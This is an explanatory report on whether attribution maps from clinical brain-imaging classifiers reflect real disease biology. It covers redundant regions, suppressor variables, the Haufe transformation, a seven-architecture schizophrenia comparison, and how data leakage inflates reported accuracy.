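# Checking whether the explanations of clinical brain classifiers are biologically valid

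## Classifiers, attribution maps and biomarkers: the background

A clinical brain classifier is a program that takes a recording of someone's brain, usually an MRI scan or an EEG, and estimates whether that person has a particular disorder. Researchers have built classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, autism, depression and many other conditions. Most modern classifiers are too complicated to interpret directly, so researchers apply an attribution method to the trained classifier. This method scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The scores, laid over an image of the brain, form an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heat map). Researchers often report the highest-scoring regions as possible biomarkers of the disorder.

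That last step needs separate justification, because a classifier can be right about nearly every patient while its map highlights something unrelated to the disorder, such as a difference between two hospitals' scanners.

### From a scan to numbers

Structural MRI uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make a three-dimensional picture of the brain's anatomy. Grey matter, white matter and fluid appear in different shades, so the picture shows whether a structure has shrunk or the cortex has thinned.

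Functional MRI uses the same kind of scanner to take a coarser picture of the whole brain every second or two. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag the activity of nearby nerve cells by several seconds. In many clinical studies the person lies still with no task, which researchers call the resting state.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, rather than a scanner, to measure voltage changes hundreds of times a second. It shows precisely when brain activity occurs but only roughly where, because the skull and scalp smear the signals together.

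The most direct way to give a classifier a scan is as voxels, the small cubes that make up the image. Voxels are often about a millimetre on a side, so one structural scan contains millions of them. Before classification, software usually removes the skull from the image and aligns each brain to a common template, so that a given voxel covers roughly the same place in every brain.

Regional measures are more compact. An atlas divides the brain into named regions, and software reports a volume or a thickness for each.

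Studies usually summarize functional MRI data as a functional connectivity matrix, which contains the correlation over time between the average signals of every pair of brain regions. Two regions whose signals rise and fall together get a value near 1. Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, used 268 regions, which gives 35,778 distinct pairs per person. EEG studies can build similar matrices between electrodes, or use the strength of the signal in different frequency bands.

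Each of these numbers is a feature, and there are usually far more features than people. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging* (O'Connell, Cannon and Ó Broin, 2023) reviewed 55 studies, which had about 828 participants on average. With thousands of features and a few hundred people, a classifier can tell two groups apart in many ways, some of which will rely on chance differences in the sample.

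### Training a classifier and measuring it

Researchers train a classifier on people whose diagnoses they already know. The classifier computes a score from one person's features, and the training procedure compares that score with the person's label, "patient" or "control". It then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, slightly to reduce the error, and goes through the whole set of people many times. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, and its score is a weighted sum of the features. A convolutional neural network, a common choice for whole scans, passes the image through layers of small filters and has far too many weights for anyone to work out what it does by inspecting them.

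The label is a clinician's diagnosis. O'Connell and colleagues point out that for psychiatric disorders, this diagnosis rests mainly on life history and questionnaires. The classifier therefore learns to reproduce a clinical judgement, and ordinary training does not separate the differences that come from the disease from any other differences between the two groups.

Accuracy is the share of people the classifier labels correctly. It misleads when the groups are unequal. With 90 controls and 10 patients, for example, a classifier that labels everyone a control is 90% accurate. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on group sizes in this way, or on the cut-off score researchers choose to separate patients from controls. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is guessing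 and 1.0 is perfect separation.

Neither number is very informative when it is calculated on the training set, since a large network can memorise the people in it. Researchers therefore use cross-validation. In the k-fold version, they split the sample into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been tested. With 100 people and ten folds, each person gets a prediction from a classifier trained on 90 others.

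The average over folds estimates how well a classifier trained the same way would do on new people *from the same pool*. If most patients in the pool were scanned on one machine and most controls on another, the held-out data contain the same difference, and a classifier that has learned to recognise the scanner will still score highly. Cross-validation also goes wrong when information about the test participants reaches the training procedure. *Evaluating machine learning models and their diagnostic value*, a textbook chapter, calls the result of this leakage optimism bias.

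Published accuracies are high. O'Connell and colleagues reviewed 55 studies that applied convolutional networks to structural MRI. The best test accuracy each study reported for its main task averaged 89% across the studies. They found no use of an interpretability method in 38 of the 55.

### An attribution map with three regions

As an example, a linear classifier for an invented disorder uses three features: how many standard deviations the volumes of a person's hippocampus, visual cortex and insula fall below the healthy average. Its trained weights are 2, 0.5 and 0, respectively, and it classifies a person as a patient when the weighted sum exceeds 1. Here is the sum for one patient.

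| Region | Shortfall in this patient | Weight | Attribution (shortfall × weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Visual cortex | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insula | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 3.5, so the answer is "patient". The last column is the attribution map. Most of the decision came from the hippocampus.

The insula is this patient's most abnormal region, yet its attribution is zero. The disorder may shrink the hippocampus and insula together, so that the classifier needed only one of them to tell the groups apart. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, make the same point about Alzheimer's disease. They note that a classifier may need only a few regions, for instance in the medial temporal lobe, and that this is not evidence that the disease spares the others. In the connectivity data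 of Adkinson and colleagues, non-overlapping sets of connections often predicted about equally well while implicating different brain networks. An attribution map therefore describes a classifier, and further evidence is needed before it can be read as a description of a disorder.

A linear classifier has one weight per region, so each region's contribution to a prediction can be calculated exactly. A deep network has no such weights, so attribution methods have to estimate the contributions, and different methods can give different maps for the same prediction. Researchers tend to base biomarker claims on group maps, which average the maps of many patients.

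### Biomarkers, and three questions

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, defines a biomarker as "a defined characteristic that is measured as an indicator" of normal biology, of a disease process, or of the response to an exposure or treatment. It lists seven kinds. A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease or identifies a subtype of it. A prognostic biomarker indicates how likely a person who already has the disease is to have some event or get worse. A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely than others to respond, well or badly, to a treatment. Separating patients from controls is relevant only to diagnostic biomarkers.

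A biomarker must be a "defined characteristic", and an attribution map alone does not provide one. If a map shows a bright patch over the hippocampus, researchers still need to define a measurement, such as hippocampal volume in millilitres from a stated type of scan and a stated procedure, before they can begin the formal stages of validation.

A sentence such as "our classifier identified the hippocampus as a biomarker" therefore runs together three questions:

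1. Does the model predict?
2. Does the map describe the model?
3. Does what the map shows belong to the disorder?

Accuracy, AUC and cross-validation address only the first question. The second is about faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the classifier used, whether or not using it was sensible. Evidence on the third usually comes from biological agreement, which is the match between the map and independent knowledge of the disorder. Agreement is not quite the same as a yes to the third question, because independent knowledge has gaps. A map that disagrees with it could in principle be a discovery, but would need much stronger support than a map that agrees.

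*Identifying and Predicting Autism Spectrum Disorder Based on Multi-Site Structural MRI* describes an earlier framework by Kohoutová and colleagues that separates model-level, feature-level and biology-level assessment. The biology-level assessment draws on previous literature and other studies.

An attribution map can be faithful to its classifier without agreeing with the biology, or the reverse. Suppose independent research has linked the invented disorder to the hippocampus and insula and found the visual cortex to be normal. Four classifiers and their maps might then look like this.

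| | Map agrees with known biology | Map disagrees with known biology |
|---|---|---|
| **Map is faithful** | The classifier uses the hippocampus, and the map highlights the hippocampus. | The classifier uses the visual cortex, where two scanners give different readings, and the map highlights the visual cortex. |
| **Map is unfaithful** | The classifier uses the visual cortex, and the map highlights the hippocampus. | The classifier uses the hippocampus, and the map highlights the visual cortex. |

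Faithful but irrelevant maps (top right) occur in practice. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cite systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest radiographs that relied on image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart rather than on the lungs. In brain imaging, *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* warns that a model's raw weights may reflect head motion or machine noise. *Data-driven vestibular fMRI in PPPD and residual dizziness after BPPV*, a review of brain imaging in dizziness disorders, adds scanning site and medication as possible influences. Patients often take drugs that controls do not, so a classifier can pick up the effect of the treatment. A faithful map is still useful in these cases because it shows that the classifier relies on the wrong features.

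The bottom-left cell is worse because a reader who expects to see the hippocampus highlighted will see it and may not notice that the classifier is relying on scanner effects. Popular methods are not necessarily faithful. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that two of the most common, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, failed systematically in tests with known signals on about 45,000 brain scans.

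### How often anyone tests the third question

In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) reviewed 75 studies and recorded how each had checked its explanations. They use "biological validity" for the third question and "fidelity" for what this report calls faithfulness.

| Check of biological validity | Studies (of 75) |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
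| Qualitative only | 31 |
| Quantitative | 18 |

Qualitative validation typically meant comparing the highlighted regions with regions reported in earlier papers. This is a weak test because the literature on any common disorder mentions so many regions that an author who looks for a precedent will usually find one.

Even the count of 18 slightly overstates how much of this work has been done for clinical classifiers. The review covered deep learning on MRI, CT and PET but not EEG, and it included work on predicting age, outlining tumours and generating images. Its tables list only eight of the 18 under disease classification. Four of those eight used repeated scans of people who went on to develop Alzheimer's disease, subtracting the later scan from the earlier one to see where the brain had changed. Few disorders have a reference of this kind. Two of the 18 compared their maps with a meta-analysis,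 which pools the findings of many independent studies, but neither classified disease. One predicted brain age and the other identified the mental task a person was doing.

More recently, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) surveyed about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025 in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*. They say that many of these studies validated their explanations quantitatively, but that the researchers mostly chose the metrics by intuition. They also describe studies in which researchers relied mainly on intuition, hypotheses and previous findings to support their explanations, an approach they call prone to bias. They found only one study that checked its results against both neuropathology and the judgement of neurologists. It concerned Alzheimer's disease, where post-mortem tissue can show the pathology directly.

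"Quantitative" also means different things in the two reviews. The 18 studies in Munroe and colleagues compared explanations with an outside reference, such as a segmentation, a clinical score or tissue. Most of the metrics in Rahman and colleagues come from computer vision and measure how a model's output changes when the features ranked highly by the map are removed or altered. Those metrics are relevant to the second question, but a study can score well on them without addressing the third. Anyone judging a paper that reports "quantitative validation" should therefore check what the authors compared the map with.

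### The order of the checks

The checks go in sequence because each one takes the result of the one before for granted.

1. **The source of the accuracy.** Researchers look for leakage and for confounds, meaning differences between patients and controls other than the disorder. If the accuracy comes from the scanner, a perfect map will be a map of the scanner.
2. **Faithfulness.** They test whether the map describes what the classifier used. Without this, agreement with known biology could be the bottom-left cell of the table.
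3. **Stability.** They retrain the classifier with another random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), another sample or another architecture, and compare the maps. If the maps differ widely, there is no single map to interpret. In 62 of the 75 studies, Munroe and colleagues found no test of robustness, their term for this.
4. **Biological agreement.** They compare the map with meta-analyses of the disorder, and then with its known circuits and pathology.
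5. **Biomarker validity.** They turn the highlighted region or connection into a defined measurement and test that measurement, without the classifier, in patients who played no part in the training.

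## Why an accurate classifier can highlight the wrong features

Better data and attribution methods would prevent some misleading maps, but not all. Even if a study has no confounds or leakage, so that patients and controls differ only in the disorder, and the attribution method gives the exact contribution of every region, the map can still omit a region that the disorder affects or highlight one that it doesn't. This is because training adjusts the weights to separate the two groups, and the weights that do this best can be a poor guide to where the groups differ.

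### Redundant regions

Take two regions that a disorder shrinks together, so that each person's shortfall, x, is the same in both. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ gives that person the score

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

If two brain regions always shrink by the same amount, a linear classifier's score depends only on the sum of their weights. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give every person the same score, so they have the same accuracy, AUC and errors. So do the weights (3, −2), which would suggest that shrinkage in the second region is a sign of health. Scanning more patients does not help to choose between these weights as long as the two regions keep shrinking together.

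When several sets of weights are equally accurate, a detail of the training procedure usually determines which one the classifier uses. Many procedures add a penalty for large weights, known as regularization. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the classifier uses both regions. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, it is 1 for all three, and in real data a little noise is often enough to make the classifier use only one region. Two research groups with the same patients could therefore publish one biomarker or two, depending on a setting unrelated to the disorder. A deep network has far more equally accurate sets of weights, and a different random seed may be enough to change which one it learns.

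Real regions are rarely exact copies of each other, but a small difference between them can make the weights even more misleading. Suppose region B equals region A plus some extra measurement noise. The disorder changes both by the same amount on average, but the best possible classifier gives region B a weight of zero, because region B adds no information about the diagnosis beyond what region A provides. The insula in the earlier three-region example could have lost its weight this way.

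### Suppressor variables

Redundancy can remove an affected region from the map. A different mechanism, suppression, can add an unaffected one.

Let z be the disease signal, which is +1 in patients and −1 in controls, with equal numbers of each. Let d be noise that has nothing to do with the diagnosis. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, so its standard deviation is 2. The classifier receives two measurements:

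- region 1 = z + d
- region 2 = d

A classifier that uses region 1 alone is right only about 69% of the time. If it labels someone a patient whenever region 1 is above zero, it classifies a patient correctly when 1 + d > 0, or d > −1. That cut-off is half a standard deviation below the mean of d, and about 69% of a normal distribution lies above it. The same holds for controls by symmetry. A classifier that uses region 2 alone is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

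With the weights (1, −1), the score is (z + d) − d = z, and the accuracy is 100%. A classifier that used only region 1 would misclassify the following two people.

| Person | z | d | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 1 − region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Control | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |

Region 2 is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the disorder that a classifier uses to cancel noise in a feature that is related to it. Its weight is as large as that of region 1. The attribution map for the patient in the table is even more misleading. Multiplying each value by its weight gives −2 for region 1 and +3 for region 2. The map is exact and faithful to the classifier, but all of the evidence for "patient" appears to come from a region that the disorder does not affect.

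Ordinary variables such as age can be suppressors. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts an age-dependent baseline and therefore gives age a weight. Head size could act as a suppressor in structural MRI, since people with large heads tend to have large hippocampi whether or not they are ill.

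Unlike a confound, a suppressor has no relation to the diagnosis, even within the study's own data. Researchers often match patients and controls for age so that age cannot act as a confound. Matching turns age into a suppressor, because age still affects the brain in both groups and a classifier can still improve its predictions by correcting for it.

Even a classifier's largest weights can belong to features that barely correlate with the class label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed a two-channel example in which the first channel correlated 0.83 with the label and the second only 0.04. The optimal linear classifier, whose score correlated 0.92 with the label, gave the second channel twice the weight of the first.

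### The Haufe transformation

The same paper contains the standard correction for linear models. A classifier runs from the measurements to a score, which Haufe and colleagues call a backward model. They convert it into a forward model, which runs from the score back to the measurements:

x = a·s + ε

Here x is the list of regional measurements, s is the classifier's score, and ε is the part of the measurements that the score does not account for, all with their averages subtracted. The activation pattern, a, lists for each region how much that region's measurement tends to change when the score rises by one unit.

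To find a, they require ε to be uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with s then removes ε:

Cov(x, s) = a·Var(s)

The score is itself a weighted sum of the measurements, so Cov(x, s) equals Σw, where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the regions. Therefore

a = Σw / Var(s)

In words, multiply the weights by the covariance of the data, then divide by the variance of the score.

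In the example, z has variance 1 and d has variance 4. The variance of region 1 is 5, the variance of region 2 is 4, and the covariance between them is 4, because d is all they share. With the weights (1, −1), the multiplication gives:

- region 1: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
- region 2: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The score equals z, so its variance is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. The activation pattern is (1, 0), which places the disorder only in region 1.

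The transformation also handles redundancy. The pattern depends on the weights only through the score. When the two regions were identical, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all gave the same score, so they all produce the same pattern, with equal values for both regions. The noisy region B also gets the same value as region A.

Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a structured distractor 60% and random noise 30%. They correlated each classifier's weights with the true location of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for plain logistic regression. Two forms of regularization raised it to 0.65 and 0.76, but all the classifiers still put large weights on a corner that contained only the distractor. After the transformation, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

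Researchers now use the method routinely with linear models. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, computed the covariance between each functional connection and the predicted score in every training fold, then averaged over 40 splits of the data. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applied the method to magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, using the implementation in the MNE-Python toolbox.

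Even in the linear case, the pattern is only as good as the score. Suppose that a poorly trained classifier in the example used region 1 alone, with weights (1, 0). Its score would be z + d, which still contains the noise, and the transformation would give (5, 4) before the division. The pattern would highlight region 2 almost as strongly as region 1, although the classifier ignored region 2 and the disorder does not affect it. Haufe and colleagues warn about this effect and suggest checking the decoding accuracy before interpreting a pattern.

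For ordinary least squares and linear discriminant analysis, two standard linear methods, the transformed map, or pattern, is provably proportional to each region's covariance with the diagnosis. With two groups, this amounts to the difference between the group averages in each region, which a researcher could calculate without training a classifier. The equivalence is not exact for regularized classifiers or logistic regression. Still, anyone who presents a transformed map as a discovery made by machine learning should check whether a simple group comparison produces the same map.

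### Non-linear classifiers

A deep network has no single list of weights to multiply by the covariance matrix. Each region's covariance with the network's output is easy to calculate, but it can miss the nonlinear effects that would justify using a network.

Suppose a disorder is present when two brain regions are both above normal or both below it, and absent when one is above and the other below. Each region is then high in half of the patients and half of the controls. Its covariance with the diagnosis is zero, so a linear correction would assign no importance to either region, although together they determine the diagnosis. Computer scientists call this an XOR problem.

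*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the correction to non-linear models with a method named PatternLocal. The method fits a linear model that approximates the network near one person's input. It then applies a version of the Haufe transformation to this local model, giving more weight to training examples that resemble that input. In an XOR problem with an added suppressor, three common attribution methods gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

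Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64 × 64 pixel images in which the informative pixels are known. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the informative shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, it did no better than two simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse, even though edge detectors do not use the classifier at all. The shapes in that benchmark have sharp outlines, which suits edge detectors. The detectors failed in the examples shown from a second test, on MRI slices with artificial lesions. The method also needs images that line up with one another and enough training data similar to each person. Brain scans usually line up, but it is doubtful that a couple of hundred participants provide enough similar data.

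### How attribution methods treat suppressors

Researchers mostly apply ordinary attribution methods with no correction. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested such methods on 100 generated datasets, each containing 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distractor occupied the upper-left and upper-right. The upper-right corner therefore had no relation to the class, but a classifier could use it to cancel the distractor in the upper-left. They trained linear classifiers, which reached nearly perfect accuracy at the strongest signal level, and compared the attribution maps with the true signal.

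Most of the maps highlighted the upper-right corner, where the distractor was. These included the maps from the raw weights, layer-wise relevance propagation, and two popular methods that work with any classifier. LIME fits a local linear model, and SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. Some methods gave the distractor's corner much more importance than the lower-left corner, which contained only signal. Wilming and colleagues summarized performance as the probability that a true signal pixel ranks above a pixel without signal. This probability levelled off near 0.6 for LIME, where 0.5 is chance, and approached 1 for the Haufe pattern and three related methods.

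Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then derived formulas for a two-feature problem similar to the worked example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They found that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. A few methods, including the Haufe pattern, gave the suppressor exactly zero importance. All of these methods use the correlations in the training data, but that is not sufficient, because a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features still assigned importance to the suppressor.

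Applied to the worked example, the main approaches give these results.

| Measure | Region 1 | Region 2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, which equals the weight in a linear model | 1 | −1 |
| Value × weight, for the patient in the earlier table | −2 | +3 |
| Accuracy lost when the region is set to zero | 50 points | 31 points |
| Haufe pattern | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows that removing the suppressor lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%. A map that highlights the suppressor will therefore do well on a faithfulness test that removes highly ranked features.

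Both analyses used linear problems with suppressors that had no relation to the target. Real features are seldom completely unrelated to the target, and Wilming and colleagues say the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. They recommend that researchers simulate data resembling their own, with a known signal, and check which features their chosen method highlights.

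### Is crediting a suppressor a mistake?

However, a map meant to show how the classifier works would be unfaithful if it left out region 2, because the classifier needs that region to get from 69% to 100% accuracy.

Wilming and Haufe's groups accept part of this. Wilming and colleagues agree that knowing which inputs influence a model may help with debugging. But they object that methods that vary one feature at a time create inputs that never occur, because the noise in region 2 never changes without the same change in region 1. Haufe and colleagues (2024) go further and question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the worked example, the score equals z, so it does not vary with region 2 across real people.

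However, the reply seems right about faithfulness. Suppose a software update adds 3 to every measurement of region 2 and leaves region 1 unchanged. The score becomes z − 3, which is negative for everyone, so the classifier labels every patient a control. An engineer would want to know in advance that the score depends on region 2, which the weights show and the Haufe pattern of (1, 0) does not.

The reply fails as a defence of biomarker claims, because someone who reports region 2 as a possible biomarker is making a false statement about patients. An explanation method has what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property if the features it gives non-zero scores are always statistically associated with the target. Most popular methods lack this property, so the association needs separate evidence.

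Researchers can easily get some of that evidence by comparing patients with controls on each highlighted region alone, preferably in people who were not in the training set. A clear difference rules out a pure suppressor. If there is no difference, the region may be a suppressor, it may matter only in combination with others, as in the XOR problem, or the sample may be too small. A paper that still calls the region a biomarker should show that the combination distinguishes patients from controls. Wilming and colleagues similarly propose keeping only the features that are both highlighted in the attribution map and associated with the target in a statistical test.

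### Seven classifiers for schizophrenia

The examples so far are artificial, but *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger, 2026) compares classifiers trained on real patients. The researchers trained seven neural network architectures, with five-fold cross-validation, on structural scans of 101 people with schizophrenia and 91 controls from three research sites. They hypothesized that classifiers that had learned the physiology of schizophrenia would highlight plausible anatomy and eventually converge.

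The seven architectures performed about equally well. Each averaged above 70% accuracy, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.85, and the differences in accuracy were not significant (F(6, 28) = 0.371, p = 0.891). Five folds per architecture were too few to detect a small difference, so the seven may not have been equally accurate. Still, accuracy gave no reason to trust one architecture's map over another's.

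Jelitzki and colleagues made the maps with Grad-CAM, using held-out scans that the network had classified correctly. They then removed architectures in stages. They rejected an architecture if more than half of its map lay outside the brain, though they were more lenient with the controls' maps. They also required the maps to be consistent from person to person, and the centre of the map to differ between patients and controls.

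| Architecture | Earlier training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | None | Failed: too much of the map outside the brain |
| OhNet | None | Failed: too much of the map outside the brain |
| Med3D10 | Mixed medical images | Failed: too much of the map outside the brain |
| RiekeNet | MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease | Failed: too much of the map outside the brain |
| Mixed Convolution | Video clips of people moving | Failed: no clear difference between patients' and controls' maps |
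| BrainID | Synthetic brain images | Kept |
| ResNet18 | Video clips of people moving | Kept |

The four failures at the first stage are strange because software had already removed the skull and everything else around the brain from the scans, so there was no anatomy there to highlight. The networks may have responded to the outline of the brain, or Grad-CAM may have misplaced the highlights. Its maps are coarse, though Jelitzki and colleagues had already added a margin around the brain to allow for some blurring.

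For BrainID and ResNet18, they next located the voxels where the maps of patients and controls differed most reliably. The top 1% of voxels for one network had no overlap with the top 1% for the other. If each set forms a few compact clusters, this will often happen with two unrelated maps. The result is therefore roughly what one would expect if the maps were unrelated, whereas the hypothesis predicted that they would converge.

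Jelitzki and colleagues then relaxed the criterion, took the whole area where each network's maps differed between the groups, and looked at the strongest 1% of the overlap. Most of it was in the frontal lobes, particularly on the right. Two regions, the right superior frontal gyrus and part of the right inferior frontal gyrus, appeared in both individual maps and in the overlap. They regard this as support for their approach, since earlier studies of schizophrenia also report frontal changes.

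That support is weak because they relaxed the threshold after finding nothing at the stricter one, and they had already discarded five of the seven architectures, mostly for having implausible maps. The frontal lobes are also large, so a map could highlight part of them by chance, and the literature they cite reports temporal and subcortical changes in schizophrenia as well. The result is still a reasonable hypothesis about two frontal regions, which someone could test in other patients.

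The study cannot establish why the maps diverged. Schizophrenia is associated with subtle changes across much of the brain, so redundancy is a natural explanation, since different networks could have reached the same accuracy using different regions. Suppressors may have contributed, and so may Grad-CAM itself, which consistently failed to locate known features in the tests that *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* describes. The two remaining networks also received images at different resolutions, which may have affected their maps. Each architecture's maps came from a single trained network, the one from its best fold, so some of the differences might have appeared even between two training runs of the same architecture.

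## Checking that the accuracy comes from the disorder

Redundant regions and suppressor variables can make an attribution map misleading even when the classifier's accuracy comes from the disorder. Often the accuracy comes from leakage or a confound instead, and the map then reflects that leakage or confound, however good the attribution method is.

Checks on the map may not reveal that test data leaked into the choice of connections. If researchers choose the most promising connections using everyone's data and only then cross-validate, every fold uses the same connections, so the maps from different folds look stable. Removing the highest-ranked connections lowers the measured accuracy, so the map also looks faithful. Yet Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, found that the weights of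 models trained this way had a median correlation of only 0.39 to 0.72 with those of properly trained models, depending on the dataset and the prediction target.

### Choosing features before dividing the data

Because there are so many connections, researchers often keep only those that differ most between patients and controls. They should make this selection separately within each training set. If they make it once using all participants, the test participants' data influence which features are selected.

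An example with pure noise shows how much this can matter. The dataset has 442 patients, 442 controls and 6,670 features, one for each pair of 116 brain regions. Every feature is an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to the diagnosis, so no classifier can do better than 50% on new people. Researchers keep the 1,000 features with the largest group difference across all 884 people and then run five-fold cross-validation. In each fold, the classifier weights each feature by the difference between its averages in the training patients and the training controls.

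A feature's t statistic is its group difference divided by the standard error of that difference, which here is √(2/442), or about 0.067. If a feature is pure noise, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so t² averages about 1.

1. Keeping 1,000 of 6,670 features means keeping the top 15%, which are those with |t| above 1.44. Among these, t² averages 3.72.
2. The held-out people helped to decide which features passed, so their group differences tend to have the same sign as those in the training set. For a chosen feature, the training difference times the held-out difference averages (3.72 − 1) × 2/442, or 0.0123. Over 1,000 features, this puts the average scores of held-out patients and controls 12.3 apart.
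3. Within each group, the variance of the scores equals the sum of the squared weights, about 1,000 × (3.72 + 0.25) × 2/442, or 18. The extra 0.25 is there because the weights come from only four-fifths of the people and are therefore noisier. The standard deviation is about 4.2.
4. The two groups' scores are therefore 12.3/4.2, or 2.9, standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them is 1.45 standard deviations from each average, and about 93% of a normal distribution lies on the correct side of it.

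Cross-validation therefore gives an expected accuracy of about 93%, when the true accuracy is 50%. The weights from any two folds would also correlate at about 0.92, so the weight map would look very stable even though it reflects only noise. If the researchers had chosen the 1,000 features using only the training data in each fold, the expected gap between the groups would have been zero.

Real connections are correlated with one another, which reduces the effect. If the 1,000 chosen connections carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the groups would be about 0.9 standard deviations apart and the accuracy would be roughly 68%, which is still publishable for many psychiatric disorders.

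Anyone with the code can test for this kind of leakage by shuffling the diagnoses among the participants and rerunning the whole pipeline, including feature selection. Without leakage, the accuracy should average 50%, but in the example it would again be about 93%. Shuffling the diagnoses only after feature selection would hide the leak. The test also can't detect confounds, because shuffling breaks the link between the diagnosis and the scanner too.

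### How much leakage inflates real results

In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) audited three public Parkinson's datasets by keeping the data and model fixed while changing the evaluation. None of the datasets contains brain scans, but one, like connectivity data, has far more measures than people, with 22,277 measures of gene activity in the blood of 59 people. They ranked these measures by how strongly they differed between patients and controls and kept the top 50. The AUC was 0.998 when they ranked the measures using everyone's data, but 0.711 when they used only the training data in each fold.

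Ranking the measures by variance, which does not use the diagnoses, gave an AUC of about 0.5 whether the ranking was done on everyone or within folds. Filtering features on the full dataset is therefore much less risky when the filter does not use the diagnosis, and researchers should state in the methods section whether theirs did.

Rosenblatt and colleagues measured the effect in models that use brain connectivity to predict age, a reasoning score and attention problems, using four large datasets. They judged each model by the correlation between predicted and actual values. These are their results for one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people.

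| Target | No leakage | Features chosen on everyone | 20% of participants duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Leakage inflated accuracy most for outcomes that are hard to predict from the brain. Age is easy to predict and gained almost nothing, while attention problems went from unpredictable to apparently moderately predictable. Psychiatric diagnoses are usually closer to attention problems than to age in how predictable they are, so their published accuracies deserve more suspicion. Sample size also matters, as leaky feature selection had the least effect on the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 participants.

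The inflation can also be small. *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers* reports that choosing protein measures on the full dataset raised one AUC for predicting Alzheimer's disease only from 0.737 to 0.773. A reader who finds this mistake in a paper therefore cannot know the true accuracy until someone reruns the analysis.

### One person in both training and test sets

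The last column of the table concerns another form of leakage. A scan contains many slices, and some people have several scans. If researchers divide the slices or scans at random, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and a network can score well by recognising people. The same problem arises with EEG when researchers cut one recording into short segments and divide them between the two sets.

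*Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes an attempt to replicate a functional MRI classifier with a reported accuracy above 99.9%. The replicators first divided the data by person. When they divided it by slice instead, accuracy rose significantly, to a median of 84%, much closer to the original figures. In the Parkinson's audit, a classifier based on voice recordings had an AUC of 0.892 when one person's recordings could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.693 when they could not.

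A paper's methods section may not reveal that the training and test sets overlap. *Code Error in "Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants"* (Miller, Portlock and colleagues, 2025) examined an autism classifier based on genetic data. The original paper stated that no individual was in both sets, but its code indexed the two sets differently, and in simulations about 80% of the test set also appeared in the training set. Correcting the error reduced the accuracy from 88% to 60%, and the journal retracted the original paper.

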